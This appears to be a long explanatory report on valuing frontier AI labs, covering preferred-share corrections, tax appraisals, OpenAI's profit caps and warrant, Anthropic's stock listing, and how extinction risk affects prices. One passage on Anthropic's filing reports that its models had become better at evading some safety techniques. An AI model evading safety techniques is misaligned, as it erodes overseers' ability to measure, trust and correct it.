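| Sale price | Investor receives | Founders and staff receive |
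|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |
| $200 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| Average: $73.3 million | $20 million | $53.3 million |

If we ignore delay, the investor paid a fair price. But the ordinary shares are worth only $6.67 each, so the post-money valuation overstates the value of the company by 36 percent and that of the ordinary shares by 50 percent.

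Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) made this kind of correction in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* for 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each class of share from legal filings and modeled what each class would receive if the company did well or badly. They then calculated the company value at which the newest shares were worth what investors had paid. Post-money valuations were on average 48 percent above that value, and 14 companies had valuations more than double it. In an earlier version of the study, they found that ordinary shares were overvalued by 58 percent and that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

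Some investors had stronger protection than the one in the example. In 14 percent of the companies, recent investors had a guaranteed return if the company listed its shares, and in 32 percent they ranked ahead of all other investors. In 2014 the payments company Square sold shares for $15.46 each, which valued it at $6 billion, and promised the buyers at least $18.56 of stock per share if it listed. When it listed at $9 a share a year later, those buyers received extra shares at the other holders' expense. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) puts Square's value just before the listing at $2.66 billion.

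These results show that the headline figure is a poor estimate of what everyone else's shares are worth. They don't show that the investors overpaid, because the method assumes they paid the right price for their own shares. In *Challenges in the Valuation of VC Backed Companies* (2022), Cornerstone Research expects valuation to become central to more disputes as more highly valued companies stay private.

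The correction is probably smaller for a frontier lab than for the average unicorn. A liquidation preference pays off only in middling outcomes, because there is nothing to claim if the lab is worthless, and preferred shareholders convert to common stock if it does very well. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). If those investors had an ordinary preference and the company then sold for half that valuation, they would take $65 billion instead of about $32.5 billion, which would cost the other holders about 7 percent of their proceeds.

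### Valuing private shares for tax and accounts

Companies need a value for their ordinary shares even when nobody is buying them. Section 409A of the US tax code penalizes employees who receive stock options with an exercise price below the share's fair market value on the grant date. They owe income tax as the options vest, plus an additional 20 percent tax. To avoid this, companies hire an independent appraiser, whose figure the tax authority generally accepts for up to 12 months unless something important changes.

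The appraiser first values the whole company, often by working backward from the latest round as Gornall and Strebulaev did, and then divides that value among the classes of shares. The option pricing method treats each class as a set of call options on the company. In the example above, founders and staff get nothing from the first $20 million of a sale. They get every dollar between $20 million and $100 million, and then 80 cents of each further dollar, because above $100 million the investor does better by converting. So:

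ordinary shares = call option at $20 million − 20% of a call option at $100 million

The first option pays $60 million on average across the three outcomes, and the second pays $33.3 million. Subtracting a fifth of the second average from the first gives the $53.3 million in the table.

Appraisers usually price these options with the Black-Scholes formula, which requires estimates of how much the company's value will fluctuate and the time until a sale. The formula assumes a much thinner tail than the distributions in the previous section. With volatility of 80 percent a year and three years to a sale, it gives a company only about a 0.1 percent chance of reaching 28 times its present value. For the example lab, with p at 2 percent, that chance is twenty times as high. The thinner tail makes little difference to the value of ordinary shares if the appraiser has matched the model to a recent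 price, but it could make an estimate badly wrong for a claim that pays only in the top outcome.

In the scenario-weighted method, the appraiser lists possible futures, such as a public listing, a sale and a failure, and works out what each share class would receive in each. The table above uses this method without discounting. An appraiser can include transformative AI by adding a row, but then has to defend the probability assigned to it. Some appraisers combine the two methods by using option pricing within each scenario.

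The last step is a discount for shares that are hard to sell. One estimate of this discount is the cost of insuring against a fall in the share's value until the holder can sell. A 25 percent discount would reduce the $6.67 share to $5. Employees could therefore receive options priced at $5 in the same month that an investor pays $10 a share, without anyone having made a mistake. This helps explain the gap between FairX's $40 million option valuation and the $105 million implied by the price investors paid.

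Investors tend to raise the reported value of their stakes after a funding round at a higher price. Amazon attributed the $50.5 billion increase in the value of its Anthropic stock to "observable changes in price", as quoted by AllMind. An earlier Amazon gain also followed a funding round, Anthropic's Series G, according to Fortune (2026). So when Amazon's accounts show the same value as a funding announcement, they don't provide independent evidence of what Anthropic is worth.

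A lab can report a paper loss because its own price has risen. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025 was an accounting charge. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts OpenAI's net loss for the same year at $60.4 billion and its operating loss at $20.9 billion, and attributes the difference to changes in the value of securities. A valuer who based a forecast on the net losses would be counting the effect of investors' optimism as an operating cost.

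### OpenAI's four prices

OpenAI's reported valuation rose more than fivefold in 18 months.

| Date | Valuation | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $6.6 billion of new money, which investors could ask to have back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | Up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, falling to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year |
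| October 2025 | $500 billion | Employees sold about $6.6 billion of their holdings, with no new money for the company |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $122 billion of new money |

Part of the increase is new money. The last valuation reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) includes the $122 billion raised in that round. Without that cash, OpenAI was valued at $730 billion. With the same correction for the March 2025 round, existing holdings gained about 66 percent, then 67 percent, then 46 percent, a fourfold rise overall, ignoring other share issues.

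Such a rise doesn't prove that the first price was too low, because a fairly priced share can quadruple after good news. The chance of that can't be much above one in four, though. If it were, buyers could expect a large profit even if the share were worthless in every other case. Allowing for a normal return of 15 percent a year, the limit over 18 months is about 31 percent.

Anthropic's rise is harder to attribute to luck. Notice (2024), a report on its share classes, gives a post-money valuation of $18.1 billion for early 2024. The Series H figure in 2026 was about 53 times that. If existing shares rose by only half that multiple, because the company sold new shares in between, the chance of such a rise from a fair starting price was at most 5 percent. But Anthropic is famous because it succeeded. Among a few hundred fairly priced start-ups, several could rise this much, and an observer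 who looked only at those would wrongly conclude that investors always value start-ups too low at first.

Valuing OpenAI was difficult in practice because the figure went out of date so quickly. A 26 percent holding was worth $130 billion at the October 2025 price and $190 billion six months later, before dilution by the new investment. The tax rules can allow a 12-month-old appraisal, which in March 2026 would have missed more than half of the company's value. In an exchange of claims, however, a general rise need not favor either side, because the claim given up may have gained as much as the claim received.

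Investors in the first two rounds made their money conditional on a restructuring, which they expected to improve their claims. The $157 billion and $300 billion prices therefore already included some chance that the charity would give up its old right, so using either price to value that right would be circular.

### Anthropic's listing

A stock market listing removes some of these difficulties. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones, many more people can trade, and the company has to publish its accounts. Because Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares carry the same right to payouts, one price can reasonably apply to both.

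Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the danger, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. The filing describes what might happen, but investors have to estimate the probability and size of the loss themselves to price these risks.

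They had more evidence about the ordinary business. Anthropic made $16.2 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss. By Mowshowitz's figures, revenue still grew 45 percent in those three months.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that the earlier $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40 to 50 percent. With a margin below 35 percent, fair value would fall by 70 to 81 percent. Applied to the $965 billion, that drop leaves $183 billion to $290 billion. So a modest disagreement about computing costs can change the valuation as much as a disagreement about transformative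 AI.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The whole company was valued at $1.5 trillion (AP, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*). The first trades were at $111.50, which briefly raised its value to more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

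Anthropic listed its shares in a weak market. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to a December report by 24/7 Wall St., and major US indexes hit seven-month lows on the day of the listing. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes the listing as a widely watched test of investors' appetite for AI.

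| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| November 19, offer price | $83.00 |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 |
| November 19, close | just over $97 |
| November 24, lowest | $75.61 |
| November 24, close | $81.91 |
| December 4, close | $91.88 |

The shares fell 8.5 percent on their second day (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). The November 24 low comes from Faridi (2026), *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. The December price, which followed an 11 percent gain in one day, comes from EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*.

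The price fell 32 percent from the opening to the low three trading days later. The value of the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund fell from about $94 billion to $64 billion. For the example lab, p would have dropped from about 5 percent to 3 percent. Investors seem to have learned nothing about transformative AI that week that would justify such a change. Most of the movement probably came from a rush for scarce shares on the first day, followed by the general sell-off. A charity that had to exchange its shares for another asset that week could have gained or lost tens of billions of dollars by choosing a different day.

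OpenAI has not published a listing document. PitchBook reports that OpenAI filed one confidentially on June 8, and it plans to list in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't check how it values the shares it gives employees.

### Whose beliefs, and about which payoffs?

Market prices reflect optimists' views more heavily when pessimists cannot bet against them. Suppose five funds value a private lab at $400 billion, $600 billion, $800 billion, $1 trillion and $1.2 trillion, and any two of them could pay for the whole round. The lab can sell shares at a valuation of $1 trillion, a quarter above the funds' average, because the three funds with lower valuations can only stay out. After a listing, doubters can borrow shares and sell them, but this is harder when few shares trade, and Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of the company.

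Some investors also have reasons to buy besides the return on the shares. Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors describes a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. A supplier may accept a high share price to keep a large customer. These pressures push prices up, so the market could be overvaluing ordinary success while undervaluing transformative AI.

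Investors also have little reason to count harm to other people, because shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but don't have to cover the company's debts. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion. Other people bear the remaining $485 billion or more, and their losses don't affect the share price. Insurance would normally make the company pay for some of that risk in advance. But Anthropic warned in its filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

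Even a perfectly accurate share price would give only the average of the possible outcomes. The next table shows two sets of beliefs that lead to the same price.

| Beliefs about the lab | Value of all shares | Value of a right to everything above $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% chance of $30 trillion, 46.6% chance of $1 trillion, otherwise nothing | $1.5 trillion | about $860 billion |
| 50% chance of $3 trillion, otherwise nothing | $1.5 trillion | nothing |

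An ordinary shareholder doesn't need to know which set of beliefs is right, because the shares are worth $1.5 trillion either way. But a residual claim is worth hundreds of billions of dollars under one set and nothing under the other. Option prices at many exercise prices could in principle distinguish the two, since an option to buy the whole lab for $5 trillion has value only under the first set. However, exchange-traded options usually expire within about three years, and few have exercise prices far above the current share price.

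## What is a capped return worth, and what is the claim above the cap worth?

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's charity held this kind of right to any profit left above the caps. OpenAI never published the total of the caps, so outsiders can only guess how much profit the company had to make before the charity's right paid anything.

### What the caps were

OpenAI (2019) announced the caps in March 2019, when it set up its for-profit partnership. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples later, as it made progress and the risk fell. TechCrunch calculated that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after collecting $1 billion. Employees had caps too. Each partner agreed its own cap in advance, so no single cap applied to the whole company.

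Microsoft invested a few months later. OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was not part of the 100-times round, but would not disclose Microsoft's terms. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court, targeted a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, or roughly seven times its money. That fits a single-digit cap, but Microsoft's actual cap may have been different from its target.

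The same post cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. After 15 such increases, a cap of 100 times the investment would become a cap of about 1,540 times. At a 15 percent discount rate, $1 billion paid in 15 years is worth $123 million today, so a fixed cap is worth less to investors the longer they wait. If the cap grows by 20 percent a year, it outpaces that discount rate. The most that investors can collect is then worth more the longer they wait, and they must receive more before the charity's right pays anything.

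The order of payment is only partly known. The technology writer M.G. Siegler describes Microsoft's share as 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its investment, and 49 percent after that. On those terms, OpenAI would have had to distribute about $17 billion before Microsoft got its $13 billion back, and about $179 billion before Microsoft had received $92 billion in total. The charity also had a small stake that didn't depend on the caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign led by former OpenAI staff and legal advocates, cites a 2023 report that put the stake at about 2 percent.

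Holders of capped claims also had little power to demand payment. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees. Everyone who invested or joined the company signed an agreement that its mission came first, even if that cost them their entire stake. Employees held profit participation units, which they couldn't easily sell. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* notes that their pay therefore depended heavily on occasional sales the company organized.

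### Who gets what

If everyone else is paid before the charity, the payoffs are:

capped holders receive the total payout or the total of the caps, whichever is smaller

the charity receives the total payout minus the total of the caps, or nothing if that is negative

The second line is the payoff of a call option on the whole company. The strike price, which the holder must pay to use the option, is the total of the caps. The next table assumes the caps total $5 trillion and compares the charity's old right with a 26 percent shareholding.

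| Total payout | Capped holders | Charity's old right | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $5 trillion | nothing | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $5 trillion | $5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $5 trillion | $25 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

The shares pay the charity more than the old right does until the total payout reaches about $6.8 trillion. Above that, the old right pays more, because it gives the charity all of each extra dollar, while the shares give it 26 cents.

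The two groups would also want the company to take different levels of risk. A certain $5 trillion has the same average payout as an even chance of $10 trillion or nothing. Capped holders would get all of the certain $5 trillion and the charity would get nothing, whereas the gamble would give each group an average of $2.5 trillion.

A capped claim can be fairly easy to value. The example lab from the earlier sections has a 50 percent chance of being worth nothing, a small chance, p, of being worth $30 trillion, and is otherwise worth $1 trillion. Suppose an early investor is entitled to 0.1 percent of its payouts, up to $1 billion. The investor receives $1 billion whether the lab is worth $1 trillion or $30 trillion, so the claim is worth $500 million whatever p is. Without the cap, it would be worth $645 million if p is 0.5 percent and $1.95 billion if p is 5 percent. The charity holds the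 claim above the cap, which is hard to price because its value depends on p.

Treating the charity's right as a single option assumes that the charity gets nothing until every cap is full. But OpenAI's 2019 announcement gives the charity "any excess returns" and describes caps partner by partner, which could mean that the charity receives each investor's excess once that investor's cap is full. Suppose two investors are each due half the profits, with caps of $1 billion and $7 billion, and the company pays out $8 billion. Under this reading, the first investor keeps $1 billion of a $4 billion share and the charity gets the other $3 billion. If the charity has to wait for both caps to fill, it gets nothing. So for any given total of caps, the single option is the least that the charity's right could be worth.

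### Why standard option formulas struggle

With caps of $5 trillion, the charity's right pays $25 trillion in the example lab's top outcome and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 25p trillion dollars, where p is the probability of that outcome. Raising p from 1 to 2 percent doubles the value of the charity's right but makes the whole lab only 37 percent more valuable.

An appraiser would probably use the Black-Scholes formula. The table applies it to the example lab with p at 2 percent, which makes the lab worth $1.08 trillion. Both options last 15 years, and all amounts are present values.

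| Volatility per year | Option to buy the lab at $1.08 trillion | Right to everything above $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $326 billion | $15 billion |
| 30% | $474 billion | $105 billion |
| 40% | $606 billion | $254 billion |
| 60% | $815 billion | $576 billion |

Raising the volatility from 20 to 60 percent multiplies the value of the ordinary option by 2.5 and the value of the charity's right by 38. Given the lab's three outcomes, the correct value is $500 billion. The formula gives that value if volatility is about 55 percent, but an appraiser who didn't already know p would have no reason to pick 55 percent.

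Appraisers usually estimate volatility from the share prices of similar listed companies. Those prices mostly reflect ordinary news, such as sales figures and interest rates, and contain little information about the chance of transformative AI. The formula also assumes that the company's value changes smoothly, so an option holder can keep adjusting a matching position in the shares, but a sudden breakthrough would leave no time to adjust.

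The error can go in either direction. At 60 percent volatility, about two fifths of the lab's value in the formula comes from outcomes above $30 trillion, which the example rules out and the world economy would struggle to support. At 20 or 30 percent, the formula gives the top outcome almost no weight.

A fatter tail also makes the total size of the caps matter less. At 30 percent volatility, doubling the caps from $5 trillion to $10 trillion cuts the formula's value for the charity's right by two thirds. If outcomes instead follow a Pareto distribution with α of 1.1 and no upper limit, the same doubling cuts the right's value by only 7 percent.

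### The old right against the new shares

A 26 percent share of the example lab is worth 0.26 × (0.5 + 29p), or 0.13 + 7.54p trillion dollars. The old right, at 25p, is worth the same when:

p = 0.13 ÷ (25 − 7.54) = 0.74%

The OpenAI Foundation also received a warrant. If we assume that it gives the foundation another 10 percent of the company in the top outcome and nothing otherwise, the warrant adds 3p, and the two sides are equal when p is about 0.9 percent.

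| p | Old right | 26% of the shares | Shares and warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $125 billion | $168 billion | $183 billion |
| 2% | $500 billion | $281 billion | $341 billion |
| 5% | $1.25 trillion | $507 billion | $657 billion |

The exchange should please someone who thinks p is 0.5 percent but not someone who thinks it is 2 percent. As the earlier sections explained, there is very little evidence that could settle which of them is right.

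OpenAI's critics have used an outcome similar to the top one. The newsletter Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the worldwide value of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which range from $1.25 quadrillion to $71 quadrillion. With Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would receive less than 1 percent of that, and the charity would receive most of it.

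The answer also depends on the total of the caps, which the next table varies.

| Total of caps | Old right if p = 2% | Old right beats the shares if p is above | Old right beats shares and warrant if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $830 billion | always | always |
| $1 trillion | $580 billion | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| $5 trillion | $500 billion | 0.74% | 0.9% |
| $10 trillion | $400 billion | 1.0% | 1.4% |
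| $20 trillion | $200 billion | 5.3% | never |

The total makes little difference between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If it is below about $740 billion, the old right is worth more than the shares even when p is zero, because the right then also pays out if the firm has only ordinary success.

The real total may have been nearer the top of the table than the bottom. If first-round investors put in $100 million, their caps came to $10 billion. Microsoft's would add $92 billion, if its target was also its cap. The two funding rounds before the recapitalization were for up to $46.6 billion, and caps of ten times that amount would add up to $466 billion. The three sums total less than $0.6 trillion. But the $100 million is invented, the later investors may have had quite different terms, and the total leaves out employees' caps, which could be large.

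Delay further complicates the comparison, because the totals in the table are present values, while the actual caps were in undiscounted dollars. At a 15 percent discount rate, fixed caps of $5 trillion reached 15 years from now would be worth $0.61 trillion today, which favors the old right. If the caps started at $5 trillion and grew by 20 percent a year until then, they would be worth about $9.5 trillion today.

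The example also has no outcome between $1 trillion and $30 trillion, where the shares do best compared with the old right. If we move 10 percentage points of probability from ordinary success to an outcome of $3 trillion, the shares gain $52 billion and the old right gains nothing. Without the warrant, the point at which the two are worth the same then rises from 0.74 percent to about 1 percent.

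The shares are also less risky. With caps of $5 trillion and p at 2 percent, the old right would pay nothing 98 percent of the time, while the shares pay in half of all cases. The charity can also sell some shares to fund grants before it knows whether transformative AI will arrive. It could reasonably give up some average value for these advantages. This doesn't settle how much it should give up, and it might have been able to sell part of the old right too.

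### What the warrant promises

Descriptions of the warrant differ. Taylor wrote only of a "valuation milestone". Not For Private Gain says that the Foundation will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold over the next 15 years, which could mean at any time in that period. OpenAI's *Our structure* says more precisely that the price must have risen "greater than tenfold after 15 years", and that the amount of extra equity depends on how far the price exceeds a set price when the warrant expires.

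OpenAI's wording should take priority, since the others are summaries. On that reading, only the share price at the end counts. If the shares rose to 20 times their starting price by year 12 and then fell to nine times by year 15, the Foundation would receive nothing.

A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year, slightly more than the 15 percent return that the examples here assume investors want. But investors can earn their return partly in dividends, while the warrant depends only on the share price. If OpenAI became hugely profitable and paid most of its profits to shareholders, the price might never rise tenfold. The old right, by contrast, paid out of distributed profits.

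The test also applies to the share price rather than the company's total value. Starting from the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, a tenfold rise in the share price would make OpenAI worth $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same, or about $7.8 trillion if it issued 3 percent more shares each year.

The Information, as quoted by Obsolete, reported that the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" at a $5 trillion valuation. That figure is hard to reconcile with an ordinary option to buy at ten times today's price, which would be worth nothing at exactly $5 trillion. Perhaps the Foundation gets a block of shares as soon as the price passes the milestone, or can buy them at a much lower price. The published wording doesn't rule out either.

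OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the warrant covers, so the public can't estimate what it is owed. Investors also can't estimate how much the warrant will dilute their holdings, as PitchBook's *Q2 2026 An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) points out.

Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the deadline gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. The Foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, so this is a conflict of interest. The old right had no deadline, although caps that grew by 20 percent a year would also have penalized delay.

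### The $26.8 billion

The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 contains the only public figure that might be the warrant's value. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to about $26.8 billion of its shares.

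Those rights are very probably the warrant, because they are separate from the 26 percent holding and the warrant is the only other claim on shares that OpenAI has described. A Chinese report on the filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), lists the Foundation's assets as equity and warrants. Neither report explains how anyone arrived at $26.8 billion.

OpenAI's accounts may include a value for the Foundation's warrant. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that the company's audited statements for 2025 include a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of convertible interests and a "warrant liability". Zitron doesn't identify the warrant's holder, but if it is the Foundation, OpenAI has to update the warrant's value regularly, and an auditor has examined the method.

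We can use the $26.8 billion value of the rights to estimate how many shares the warrant might cover. If $140.2 billion was still 26 percent of the company, the company was worth about $539 billion, and the rights were worth 5 percent of that. Suppose the warrant is an ordinary 15-year option with an exercise price of ten times today's share price, and interest rates are 4 percent. With volatility of 60 percent, the Black-Scholes formula gives each option a value of about half a share, so the warrant would cover new shares equal to about 10 percent of the existing ones. With volatility of 40 percent, it would cover about 24 percent.

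The example lab gives an equally wide range. If the warrant brings 10 percent of the company in the top outcome, a value of $26.8 billion implies that p is about 0.9 percent. If it brings 3 percent, p is about 3 percent, and if it brings 30 percent, p is about 0.3 percent. Knowing the number of shares would therefore let the public infer a good deal about what the Foundation's valuers believed, and whether they would have thought the old right cheap or expensive.

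### Tesla's milestone grant

In 2018, Tesla gave Elon Musk a claim with a similar structure, and enough time has passed to compare the estimate with the result. The grant was for options on about 12 percent of Tesla's shares, split into 12 equal parts. Musk would earn the first part if Tesla's market value reached $100 billion and the last if it reached $650 billion, about 11 times its value when the board approved the plan. Each part also had a sales or profit target, and Musk had ten years to meet the targets.

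Tesla's valuers simulated many possible share-price paths, much as Schwartz and Moon did for Amazon's sales, and averaged the grant's payoff across them. Tesla reported the grant's value in its accounts as about $2.3 billion. The Delaware Court of Chancery's 2024 decision in *Tornetta v. Musk* cites an earlier estimate of $2.6 billion and a maximum value of $55.8 billion, which assumed that Tesla only just reached the last target.

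Tesla met all the targets in about five years. A lower court canceled the grant, but the Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. By then the options were worth about $139 billion, roughly 60 times the value in Tesla's accounts.

The price of Tesla's ordinary shares rose about 23-fold over the same period, so investors who traded them every day had also failed to foresee what happened. An option should rise by more than the share when things go well, so this outcome doesn't by itself show that simulations badly undervalue milestone claims.

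The $2.3 billion was also an average over possible outcomes, including many in which Musk got little or nothing. Ignoring the delay before payment, a 4 percent chance of collecting $55.8 billion would be worth about the same amount. A single success favors an estimate of 12 percent over one of 4 percent by only three to one. People also remember Tesla's grant because it paid off. Robinhood, the trading app, canceled a large award to its founders in 2023, when its shares were trading far below the prices at which the award would have paid. A fair test would compare the estimates with the results for every such grant, including those that paid nothing.

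The simulation used better information than anyone valuing the Foundation's warrant would have. Tesla's shares had traded publicly for almost eight years, and traders were buying and selling options on them. The structure of Musk's grant may still help in understanding the warrant. His exercise price was close to the share price in 2018, so passing a target gave him the whole gain since then, not just the gain above the target. If the Foundation's warrant worked that way and covered 10 percent of the company's shares, it would be worth about $450 billion at a $5 trillion valuation, which would match The Information's report.

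### Did competition make the caps irrelevant?

In May 2025, Altman defended removing the caps, writing that they had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". If several labs share the market, OpenAI may not earn enough to reach its caps, and the charity gives up little by exchanging its right to returns above them for ordinary shares.

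The example lab partly supports Altman's argument. If competition cuts the top outcome from $30 trillion to $10 trillion, and the caps total $5 trillion, the old right is worth more than 26 percent of the shares only if p is above 4.9 percent. If competition cuts it to $3 trillion, which is below the caps, the old right is worthless. Competition therefore reduces the value of the old right much faster than that of the shares. But the argument depends on how far profits would fall, and Altman gave no estimate of that.

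Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* replied that if the caps were out of reach, investors would have had no reason to push for their removal. This is a good objection, because investors had money at stake and had reportedly been balking at the caps. They may have pushed partly because they wanted a simpler structure before a stock market listing, but Obsolete found it hard to believe that complexity bothered them more than the caps did.

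But the pressure doesn't prove that investors expected transformative AI. An investor who bought in at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, with returns capped at seven times the investment, would reach the cap when OpenAI was worth about $1.1 trillion, ignoring dilution from new shares. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by March 2026. Zingales had argued that a cap of 100 times the capital invested did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. That seems right for the first investors, but a single-digit cap would worry even investors who hoped only for ordinary success.

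Low caps on later investors weaken Altman's case. If their returns above the caps went straight to the charity, the charity could have begun collecting money at a valuation of around $1 trillion, with many labs still competing and no transformative AI.

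## How does a risk of human extinction enter a price?

OpenAI's charity gave up a right that would have paid most if AI transformed the economy, and some researchers fear that the same technology could kill everyone. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

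A share pays nothing if humanity goes extinct, so a buyer only has to multiply what the share would otherwise be worth by the chance of survival. If a firm would be worth $1 trillion were humanity certain to survive, and the chance of survival is 90 percent, its shares should sell for $900 billion in total.

Now suppose the firm's managers can release a model early. This would raise the firm's value by 5 percent if people survive, but cut the chance of survival to 89 percent. The shares would then be worth:

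$1.05 trillion × 0.89 = $934.5 billion

The price rises by 3.8 percent, while everyone's risk of death rises by one percentage point. Shareholders can't escape that risk by selling, so it lowers the price they will accept only by the dividends they expect to lose.

The public's loss is far larger than the shareholders' gain. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, a figure economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. One extra percentage point of extinction risk means an average loss of about 3.4 million American lives, or very roughly $34 trillion. That is about a thousand times the shareholders' $34.5 billion gain, before counting the rest of the world.

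Many shareholders would lose on balance too. Someone with $1 million in shares would gain about $38,000 but would value the extra risk of dying at $100,000. That person should vote against the early release even though the share price would rise. By the same arithmetic, the release would benefit someone with more than $2.6 million in the firm. In practice the threshold is probably higher, because people tend to put a higher value on their lives as they get richer.

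Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In his May 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh introduced extinction under the heading "The last externality".

Extinction risk lowers the value of some claims more than others. Jones points out that AI seems most dangerous in the same outcomes where it could raise living standards most. The example lab has a 2 percent chance of being worth $30 trillion. If everyone dies instead in half of those cases, the lab's mean value falls by 28 percent, from $1.08 trillion to $0.78 trillion. But a right to everything above $5 trillion loses half its value, because it pays only in the top outcome.

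### What a dollar is worth in each outcome

Even if everyone survives, a dollar may be worth more in some outcomes than in others. People pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because they will need the money badly if their house burns down. Few would pay extra for a policy that paid out only after they had become rich.

Economists express this with state prices. A state price is what a dollar that arrives only in one particular outcome is worth today. Ignoring delay, it is the probability of the outcome multiplied by how much people will value a dollar then, compared with an ordinary dollar. A common formula for the second part is:

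relative worth of a dollar = (consumption in that outcome ÷ consumption now)^−γ

Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If transformative AI makes investors five times richer and γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth a fifth as much to them. The 2 percent chance of $30 trillion is then worth $0.12 trillion instead of $0.6 trillion.

If AI instead takes over most paid work, people who own no capital may become poorer. A dollar would then be worth more to them than it is now, and shares in a lab would partly insure them against losing their wages. The table gives values for the example lab with p, the probability of the top outcome, at 2 percent. As before, the charity's old right pays everything above caps of $5 trillion.

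| Worth of a dollar in the top outcome | Whole lab | 26% of the shares | Old right | Old right beats the shares if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.48 trillion | $125 billion | nothing | never |
| A fifth of an ordinary dollar | $0.60 trillion | $156 billion | $100 billion | 3.5% |
| The same | $1.08 trillion | $281 billion | $500 billion | 0.74% |
| Twice as much | $1.68 trillion | $437 billion | $1 trillion | 0.38% |

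So two valuers can agree on every probability and payoff and still disagree about whether OpenAI's charity made a good exchange. A valuer must also avoid counting the adjustment twice, because a high discount rate may already include some of it. For a payoff 15 years away, cutting a dollar's worth to a fifth has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 15 to 28 percent.

### Disasters, booms and insurance

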